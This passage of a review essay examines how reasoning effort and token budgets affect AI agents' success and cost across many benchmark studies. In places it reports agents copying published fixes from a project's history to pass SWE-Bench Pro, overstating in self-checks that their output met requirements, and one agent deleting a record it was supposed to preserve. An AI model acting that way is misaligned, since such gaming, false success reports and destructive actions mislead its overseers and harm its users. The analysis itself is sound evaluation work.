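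*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule. On solvable river crossings, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, but struggled with four or five pairs when it held three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes at which they failed do not show what current models can do.

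### Imagining the environment when the agent could look

Unlike a puzzle, which states all its rules at the start, a software task requires the agent to find out what is in the code. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Danger of Overthinking* that reasoning models often simulate the environment when they should be interacting with it. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning and failing to seek or use feedback, which an agent can do in a short chain of thought as well as a long one.

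"The Danger of Overthinking" reports tests of 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. Its abstract gives the number of trajectories, or agent runs, as 4,018, but its results section gives 3,908. The paper describes three patterns of failure. In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and gets little done. One agent that had to add a command-line option wrote about 20 planning steps, declared its approach sound and ended the run. In rogue actions, the agent issues several dependent actions at once, such as editing a file and running a test on it, without waiting to see whether the edit worked. In premature disengagement, the agent gives up or declares success based on its own expectations. One agent quit as soon as it learned that a file was missing.

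Cuadron and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each trajectory and score it from 0 to 10 for these patterns. Scores of 3 or less meant the agent interacted properly with its environment, and scores of 8 or more meant it ignored feedback altogether. The prompt described the three patterns but avoided the word "overthinking", so that Claude would not apply its own definition. It also left out whether the agent's fix had worked.

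To check the judge, four experts scored 20 trajectories by hand. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.8 between their scores and the judge's, but the plot behind that number has only four points, each the average for one model. A random ranking of four models would agree at least that well one time in six, so the check provides little evidence of how reliable the judge is on a single trajectory.

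Models with higher average scores resolved fewer issues. Each additional point was associated with a drop in the share of issues resolved of about 8 percentage points among reasoning models and about 16 among other models. Reasoning models had a higher average score (3.5) than other models (2.2).

These correlations do not show that overthinking caused the failures. A weak model that cannot understand the code may both fail and fall back on guesswork. In the two model families compared by size, the smaller models did have higher overthinking scores. The score also partly measures failure itself. An agent that gives up gets a high score and, almost by definition, does not fix the bug, so the judge can often infer whether a run failed without seeing the test results.

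The paper's main practical result comes from using the score to choose between several attempts by OpenAI's o1:

| Strategy | Issues resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run at low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Two runs at low effort, keeping the one with the lower score | 27.3% | $800 |
| Three runs at low effort, keeping the one with the lowest score | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One run at high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

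According to the abstract, this kind of selection can improve performance by almost 30 percent while cutting costs by 43 percent, but the two figures have different baselines. The gain is relative to a single low-effort run, which costs half as much as the two runs used for selection. The saving is relative to a high-effort run, which resolves slightly more issues than selecting from two low-effort runs. With three runs, the method beat high effort by 1.2 points and cost 14 percent less. These costs cover only o1's runs, not the judge's fees.

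The score does help in choosing between attempts. Picking one of two runs at random would resolve about 21 percent of issues, and always picking the better one would resolve 32 percent. Choosing by score achieved more than half of that possible gain. But a score that only detected runs in which the agent had given up would also help, whether or not too much reasoning was the cause.

Another comparison contradicts the idea that more reasoning tokens mean more overthinking of this kind. At high effort, o1 had a lower average overthinking score than at low effort (2.43 versus 2.77) and resolved more issues. Cuadron and colleagues acknowledge that more reasoning may have reduced overthinking here. An agent that reasons longer may also be better at noticing that it needs to check a file.

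The largest improvement came from changing how the agent requests actions. Native function calling lets a model request them in a fixed format built into its interface, instead of writing them into its text. When the researchers switched it on for o1 at high effort, the share of issues resolved rose from 29.1 to 47.7 percent and the average score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. The same change raised performance on a separate tool-use benchmark only from 36 to 41 percent, so the researchers caution that it may not account for the whole improvement. Still, some agents that seem to prefer imagining the environment to observing it may be struggling with the format for requesting actions.

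## What higher effort buys in agent tasks and what it costs

An effort setting applies to every step an agent takes, so it can change how long the agent reasons before each action, which actions it chooses and how many it needs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Their abstract reports "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the results are weaker than that, with equal or lower accuracy at higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons and higher accuracy in the other 15.

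Even if none of the 21 were ties, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 about 40 percent of the time. The comparisons also covered a narrow range of effort. For the three Anthropic models, the researchers compared no reasoning with a "high" setting of only 4,096 reasoning tokens. For the fourth model, OpenAI's o4-mini, they compared low and high effort. So higher effort did not reliably help these 2025 models, but there is little sign that it usually hurt them.

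### Accuracy at low and top effort

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models at up to five effort levels each, keeping the tasks, prompts and agent software the same. Two of their benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, consist of single questions, and the other two test agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a Linux terminal. The researchers also used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve fixing bugs and adding features in real software projects.

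The table shows the share of agent tasks each model solved at its lowest setting with reasoning on and at the highest setting tested. The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark in which agents cannot access the published solutions.

| Model | Terminal-Bench, lowest | Terminal-Bench, top | SWE-Bench Pro, lowest | SWE-Bench Pro, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.4% | 70.8% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
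| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.2% | 74.2% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4% | 82.0% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3% | 75.3% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| Inkling | 31.5% | 37.1% | 25.0% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5% | 73.0% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2% | 69.7% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

With higher effort, accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in three. The average gain was about nine points on Terminal-Bench and eight on SWE-Bench Pro.

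Higher effort helped more reliably on single questions. On AIME 2026, seven of the eight models did better at top effort than at their lowest reasoning setting, and Kimi K3 went from 65.7 to 90.7 percent. The agent results may look more erratic partly because each model attempted every agent task only once at each level, compared with ten times for every AIME problem. On a set of 44 tasks, one lucky run raises the score by 2.3 points.

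Some of the losses may also come from the benchmarks' rules. Terminal-Bench ends a run when its time is up, and SWE-Bench Pro counts a working fix as a failure if it costs more than $5. A run can therefore fail for being too slow or too expensive even if its reasoning was good. Time limits can matter a lot. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild engineering software from specifications. One model, GLM-5.3 Flash, reasoned for up to half an hour in a single turn, and four of its 13 runs ended at the three-hour limit.

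Gains seem smaller on open-ended work, where quality is a matter of degree. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had agents build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch and graded each on more than 100 criteria. Running on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code scored 86.9 out of 100 at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at max. Going from low to max closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

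He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit from higher effort in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to build statistical models of how people play a word game. From the lowest to the highest of three effort levels, the median number of new tokens roughly tripled for Claude Code and more than doubled for Codex. Quality tended to rise on all four measures, but the researchers could not establish an effect in 140 valid runs after correcting for multiple tests.

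A utility score combining quality and cost fell as effort rose in all eight groups of runs. That result depends on giving quality and cost equal weight. Someone who needs the best possible model and doesn't mind a bill of a few dollars could reasonably give quality more weight.

### Tasks won and lost

An agent can fail tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort, even when its total score rises. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. All eight models failed at least one task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

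Such reversals would happen even if the effort setting made no difference. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of solving each of the 89 tasks at either setting. It will solve about 14 tasks in the first run and fail them in the second, and it will fail about 14 others in the first run and solve them in the second. More than half the time, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as Sol's eight to five.

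Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per effort level, and they report that reversals in repeated runs occur at rates comparable to chance. They therefore describe the reversals only as observed, and do not claim that higher effort lowered the chance of solving any particular task.

The repeated runs come from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks whose developers released four runs per task at each effort level. If a task counts as solved when any of its four runs passes, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 tasks at high effort and 85 at extra high, gaining seven and losing 12. Four failures in a row can still be bad luck, since an agent that solves a task 40 percent of the time will fail all four runs about 13 percent of the time. Either way, a user who runs a task once has no guarantee that a higher setting will succeed where a lower one would have.

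### More looking up and more checking

Higher effort also changed how the agents worked. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a project's stored history can contain the fix its developers later published. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra high effort.

In one task, Sol with reasoning switched off fixed the problem from the description and the code. It made 15 model calls, which cost 19 cents. At extra high effort, it did the same work, then searched the project's history and found the published fix. It replaced its own file with the published one and confirmed that the two matched exactly. That run took 27 calls and cost a dollar. The benchmark scored both runs as successes.

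To prevent this copying, Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access. Accuracy at the highest reasoning setting then fell for all eight models, by 11.4 to 29.5 points. Raising the setting from lowest to highest improved accuracy by an average of about 26 points in the original version, but only about eight in the corrected one. Sol's 15.9-point gain disappeared. Much of the apparent benefit of higher effort on this benchmark therefore came from searching more persistently for an existing answer.

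The corrected figures may slightly understate how well high effort performs. At extra high effort, Sol still tried to find the answer online in 68.2 percent of tasks, and the blocked attempts used tokens that could have gone toward solving the problem. Looking for an existing fix is also often sensible in real work.

Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 itself passed at both the lowest and highest effort, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. They conclude that the additional checking need not change the result. But because each of these tasks had the same outcome at both effort levels, they could not have shown a check turning a failure into a success.

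Leaderboard evidence is more favorable to checking. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were 13 to 87 percent more likely to succeed when they used tools to verify a result, for example by writing a test. This correlation may not be causal, because an agent that is already close to a solution has more to verify.

A check is only useful if it covers what the user needs. In a Terminal-Bench task that required designing DNA sequences, Sol reported at top effort that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's test of that requirement. Sol's low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a software project. At max effort, it checked more but also rewrote the project's history, deleting a record it was supposed to preserve.

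### How the cost compounds

Sun and colleagues measured waste by looking only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where higher effort could not improve success. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. From low to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, the average cost rose 2.5 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and three times for Claude Sonnet 5. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost per task rose from 27 cents to $1.24.

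Input tokens, the text that the model reads, accounted for 43 cents of that 97-cent increase. This may seem odd, since an effort setting is meant to control how much a model writes. The reason is that an agent normally sends the whole record of its run back to the model with every call. If the record starts at c tokens and grows by g tokens per call, a run of T calls reads

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[c+(t-1)g\right]=Tc+\frac{gT(T-1)}{2}$$

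tokens in total. Suppose that c is 3,000 and g is 1,000. A run of 15 calls reads 150,000 tokens, and a run of 28 calls reads 462,000. The number of calls is 1.9 times as high, but the amount of reading is 3.1 times as high.

Sol's runs followed a similar pattern. On the tasks it always solved, the average number of calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at extra high, and the input charge rose by a factor of 3.5, from 17 to 60 cents. The charge rose somewhat faster than in the example, possibly because the agent also adds more text per call at high effort. A few very long runs could also explain the difference, because the amount of text the agent reads grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

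Providers reduce this cost by caching the part of the record that the model has already processed and charging less when the agent sends it again. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and new text costs the full price, the run of 15 calls costs as much as about 30,000 full-price input tokens, and the run of 28 calls as much as about 73,000. Caching makes both runs far cheaper, but the longer one still costs 2.4 times as much.

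Input is still the largest part of an agent's cost in practice. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single programming question, and input was the main source of cost even with caching. Sun and colleagues found the same on DeepSWE, where input made up 69 to 91 percent of the cost and reasoning at most 15 percent. Counting only reasoning tokens therefore misses most of an agent's cost.

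In the same study, Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every task and ranked the runs by cost. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off, while agents in the costlier runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The effort setting did not vary, so an early mistake may have caused both the repetition and the cost, as can happen with long chains of thought on single questions.

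Models also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognize a task they cannot solve.

### Switching reasoning off

Turning reasoning off can make an agent more expensive to run. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, the model made an average of 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off. The average input charge rose from 0.21 to 2.58 cents, far more than the savings on reasoning tokens, so the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much overall.

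The formula explains most of the roughly twelvefold rise in Luna's input charge, since four times as many calls means about ten times as much reading with the same invented values for c and g. A little reasoning before each action seems to have greatly reduced the number of actions Luna took, which favors planning in the chain of thought, at least in small amounts.

Accuracy, like cost, did not always rise with the effort setting. On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved 66.3 percent of tasks with reasoning off and 76.4 percent at low effort. But Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3 percent both with reasoning off and at extra high effort, and only 57.3 percent at low. Inkling did best with reasoning off.

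### The cost of waiting

More output also means more waiting. Sun and colleagues put a price on this by adding the user's time to the bill:

$$C_{\text{full}}=C_{\text{API}}+\frac{w\,N_{\text{out}}}{3600\,r}$$

Here C_API is the provider's charge, N_out is the number of tokens the model writes, r is its speed in tokens per second, and w is an hourly wage. At the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, a task with a $1.24 API charge for Sol at extra high effort costs $4.62 in total, because the user waits about six minutes. Across the agent tasks that models always solved, waiting made up 58 to 98 percent of the full cost.

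This calculation assumes the user does nothing else while waiting, so it overstates the loss for anyone who lets an agent work in the background. It also leaves out the time the agent's tools take to run, so someone who does sit and wait may lose more than it estimates.

### Trying low effort first

Users could avoid much of the waste if they knew in advance which tasks need high effort, but models cannot yet predict this reliably. When Sun and colleagues had models choose an effort level from the task description, the choices were not consistently better than random ones. Bai and colleagues found that models' predictions of their own token use were systematically too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. Difficulty ratings from human programmers were also only a weak guide. Developers can train models to choose their own effort, but these tests used off-the-shelf models.

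Sun and colleagues therefore tried a simpler rule, which they call naïve laddering. The agent starts at its lowest reasoning setting and, if an outside check shows that it failed, makes one fresh attempt at its highest. Suppose a low-effort run costs $1 and a high-effort run costs $3. If low effort solves 60 of 100 tasks, the rule costs $100 for the first attempts and $120 for the 40 retries, for a total of $220, compared with $300 for using high effort throughout. If low effort solves only 30 tasks, the rule costs $310, which is $10 more than using high effort throughout.

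Compared with using top effort throughout, the rule cut costs for seven of the eight models on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro and for four on Terminal-Bench. Kimi K3's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 73.0 to 84.3 percent while its cost fell by 30.5 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved more tasks, but its cost rose by 88.3 percent.

The paper reports that laddering matches or beats top effort in success for every model and benchmark. This was guaranteed because the researchers calculated laddering's results from runs they had already recorded, counting a task as solved if either the lowest or the highest setting solved it. The savings are a real finding, but the advantage in success partly reflects that laddering gets two attempts where top effort gets one.

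Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs for a fairer test, in which every strategy gets a second attempt after a failure. The table gives the success rate and average cost per task. "Low" and "top" are each model's low and extra high settings, except for GLM-5.2, where they are high and max.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
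| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

This is some of the best evidence that higher effort can be worth paying for. Two attempts at low effort solved far fewer tasks than one at low and one at top, so the gain did not come from the second attempt alone. Two attempts at top effort scored 3 to 14 points higher than laddering but cost 12 to 60 percent more. The choice between them depends on how much a solved task is worth. For Sol, using top effort throughout instead of laddering costs $2.25 more per task and solves about three more tasks per hundred, or roughly $73 for each additional success.

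Laddering also needs a trustworthy check, such as a set of software tests, and an agent's own assessment of its work is a poor substitute. In the word-game study by He and colleagues, agents estimated their own scores accurately when the task was to predict a player's next move, but often too optimistically when it was to simulate whole games. In one simulation run at maximum effort, the agent's internal check reported success even though almost all of its simulated games broke the rules.

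### Effort when agents work in teams

The newest evidence comes from team tasks. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) put models into small teams in which one teammate follows a script to cause a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding an important fact. They tested six models at both their lightest reasoning setting and high effort, and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone.

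| Model | Lightest setting | High effort | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 82.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 79.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5 | 78.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.9 | 56.1 | 1.0 |

High effort raised five models' scores by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Sonnet 5.5's gain could easily be due to chance, but the other five changes, including Kimi's decline, are unlikely to be.

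The averages combine opposite effects on different kinds of task. In the conflict tasks, the model has to agree on a split of resources with a teammate who threatens to walk away. All six models did worse on these at high effort, mainly because they gave in more often. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in on 96 percent of runs, up from 90 percent. The practical loss was small, since the deals models accepted after giving in were still worth 93 percent of the best possible total on average.

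In the initiative tasks, the team needs something done that nobody has assigned. In one, a supplier announces that prices will rise on Monday, and a colleague on leave has an order planned for that day. A good teammate looks through the team's queue, finds the order and places it early. High effort helped five of the models on such tasks, by about 15 points on average, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 52 to 27 percent.

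At high effort, Kimi wrote 26 percent more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. It therefore read less of the team's shared files, which contained the unassigned problem. In the runs it failed, it never mentioned the problem, so it seems to have missed it rather than noticed it and left it to someone else. This resembles what Cuadron and colleagues described in software agents, which reasoned about their environment when they should have looked at it.

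Cost is also a poor indicator of effort. Wu and colleagues found that Kimi's full evaluation cost about the same at both effort settings, even though the model reasoned more and explored less at the higher one. The shorter runs probably offset the longer reasoning.

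## Where more compute does raise success

Letting an agent work for longer also gives it more computation, and the evidence that this helps is much stronger than the evidence for raising the effort setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents with large token budgets solved many tasks that they failed with smaller ones. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that extra computation does not reliably improve results, but AISI's experiments mainly gave agents more actions rather than more reasoning before each action.

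### Three ways to spend more compute

The agent in the opera house example could use more tokens in three ways. It could write 3,000 reasoning tokens before its first search instead of 300, make ten more searches and use each result to choose the next, or answer the whole question ten times from scratch and leave someone to pick the best answer. More searches bring in new information. More attempts give the agent more chances of a good start, but they help only if someone can recognize the right answer. Longer reasoning before a search does neither, and it is the only one of the three that the criticism of free-form planning applies to.

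*Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark in which agents judge scientific ideas, gives a simple example of raising accuracy by allowing more actions. Agents could exchange up to 15, 30 or 50 messages per run, and most models became much more accurate as the limit rose. Claude models gained the most, while GPT models leveled off earlier. The agents seem to have lacked evidence that they could only collect by acting.

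### The AI Security Institute's budget sweeps

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per run improved performance by about 25 percent on two sets of software tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. (It is unclear from the post whether this means percentage points.) On AISI's own hacking exercises, about 8 percent of the tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million.

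Each further gain takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds three points, the next three points take another 10 million tokens and the three after that another 20 million. The cost per success (total spending divided by the number of solved tasks) first fell as the budget grew and then rose. Even so, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

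Newer models gained the most from large token budgets. AISI estimates how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. For the best current models in the study, that length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A test with a small budget can therefore make a new model look much closer to its predecessors than it is.

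Other tasks hardly responded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's full paper, compared the budgets that published tests typically allow with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (12 advanced math problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
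| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On HealthBench, all six models' scores leveled off within the typical budget. On the software tasks, most of the gain comes at budgets that some published tests already allow. Unless AISI removed the published fixes that Sun and colleagues discovered in the project histories, some of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro may also come from agents finding them.

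AISI thinks more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The security tests in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) suggest that the kind of task matters even within one field. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on a benchmark of defensive work.

### Why long tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the tokens that a task requires with the time a skilled person would need for it. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the researchers took the cheapest successful run by any model. The relationship was roughly

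$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{b},\qquad b \approx 0.7\text{ to }1.0$$

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Because this holds even for the runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI argues that the work itself requires more tokens and that wasteful agents don't fully explain the increase. One exercise, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

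The variation around this trend is large, and AISI's examples fit it poorly. AISI says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. Taken at face value, that is about a thousandfold increase for a task 60 times as long, whereas the formula gives at most a sixtyfold increase.

The relationship is still a good reason to expect long tasks to fail on small compute budgets. But it does not show that agents should plan at greater length, because long tasks also require agents to read more files, run more commands and fix more mistakes.

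### What a budget sweep leaves out

McFadyen and colleagues kept each model's effort setting fixed at high or extra high and capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call. They chose that cap because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. So even in the study that makes the best case for more compute, the researchers assumed that longer reasoning before a single answer eventually stops helping.

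They varied the total token budget, which also counts everything the model reads. Most of it can go to rereading the record of the run. Suppose again that the record starts at 3,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per call. A budget of 1 million tokens then allows about 42 calls, and 10 million allows about 139. The larger budget gives the agent more than three times as many actions, even if it reasons no longer before each one.

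The scoring also hides one kind of overthinking. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the researchers calculated its score after t tokens as

$$S(t)=\begin{cases}s & \text{if } t \ge \kappa\\ 0 & \text{if } t < \kappa\end{cases}$$

On most benchmarks, s is 1 if any answer in the run was right and 0 otherwise, and κ is the number of tokens used by the time the agent first gave a right answer, so the score can't fall as the agent uses more tokens. If an agent has solved 60 tasks after 1 million tokens, then replaces ten of those answers with wrong ones and solves five more tasks, the curve rises to 65, but a user who takes the agent's last answer to each task gets only 55 right answers.

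In runs where the agent got no feedback on its answers, McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or the last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not drop, because models that found a working fix kept it.

On some tasks, further submissions helped much more when the agent was told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A programmer can often provide such feedback by running tests, but someone asking an open research question usually can't. On every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, more than 90 percent of the runs without feedback ended before the agent used up its tokens, because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

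These results are compatible with the finding that longer reasoning before a given answer or action can fail to help. An agent may do best when it reasons a moderate amount before each action and is allowed many actions.

### One long run or several short ones

A fixed budget can pay for one long run or for several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two, counting a task as solved if any of the shorter runs solved it:

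| Benchmark | One long run | Ten runs, same total budget |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Splitting the budget across shorter runs helped most on the two benchmarks that only require answering questions, without working on files or programs. The evaluation used an answer key to pick out the correct run, and users would benefit only if they could identify it too. Tasks that require many connected steps gained much less. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

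*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that quality kept improving on all four of its benchmarks as agents' token use rose from 100,000 to 100 million. It measures quality in Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If one group has ten times as many independent attempts as another, the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to be in the larger group. Repeated sampling therefore gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, which makes it a natural standard of comparison.

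The agents' gains per tenfold increase in compute peaked and then declined. Once the gain falls below 400 points, more compute still helps, but starting a fresh attempt is a better use of tokens than continuing the old one.

### Tests in which higher effort helped

Although agents can lose individual tasks at higher effort, two studies found clear overall gains from raising the effort setting itself. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, gave agents the source code of real programs and asked for an input that would make the program run one particular branch of its code. This is part of what a person does when looking for security flaws. In one version of the test, the agent could check how close its input had come to the target. In the other, it had to work from the code alone. The model GLM-5.1 attempted each of 60 tasks once per setting:

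| Effort | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| High | 38.3% | 18.3% |

The model solved eight more tasks at high effort than at low effort with feedback, and seven more without it. Either gain alone could be luck, but chance would produce a combined difference this large only about one time in 40. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of effort depends on the available feedback, because scores rose steadily in one version and unevenly in the other, but the unevenness is a difference of two tasks between low and medium effort.

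Feedback still mattered more than effort. GLM-5.1 solved more tasks at low effort with feedback than at high effort without it. Across seven models at their default settings, feedback raised the average success rate from 19.3 to 36.4 percent.

Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *ScrambleToolBench*. They gave 28 software tools meaningless names such as "fn_d588", so an agent could learn what a tool did only by trying it. In each episode, the agent had to solve all five tasks, with at most 100 actions per task. In a harder version, they shuffled the names of seven tools after each task.

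When the names changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 2 of 20 episodes (10 percent) at low effort and 18 (90 percent) at high effort, a gap far too large to be luck. Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate rose from 60 to 100 percent. Low effort also did not reliably save money. Gemini wrote about 3,300 to 3,400 tokens per solved task at every effort level, while Sonnet 5 wrote 13,274 at low effort and 11,652 at high. These counts include tokens from failed episodes but exclude the text the models read.

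Part of Gemini's gain came from continuing to act. At low effort, it gave up before reaching the action limit in all 18 of its failed episodes. Sonnet 5 never gave up, and at low effort it reached the limit in every failed episode. At higher effort, it made fewer calls to tools it had already tried.

But neither model found the best plan. Suppose an agent wants the file reader, which used to be called A. It calls A and gets the network tool, which used to be called B. Since the network tool has a new name, some other tool must now be called B, so the agent should try B next. Following this chain leads to the file reader after at most six extra calls, provided the agent knew all the old names. Sonnet 5 took the next step in the chain 14.0 percent of the time at low effort and 14.1 percent at high effort, only slightly above the 10.6 percent expected from choosing at random.

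The paper's own analysis shows that Sonnet 5's search became less wasteful with higher effort, so the abstract is too harsh in concluding that more reasoning "only amplifies this expensive brute-force search". Higher effort made the model more persistent and improved its bookkeeping, which was enough to complete the tasks, but it did not improve the model's strategy.

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

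ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to work out what each action does, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Models scored below 1 percent when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two test setups. The standard setup is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

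| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapted: score | Adapted: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard setup, raising effort from low to max more than tripled the score and cut the cost by about a third. This is one of the clearest cases of higher effort helping, although the model did better with reasoning off than at low effort. In the adapted setup, effort made almost no difference to the score, partly because there was little room for improvement.

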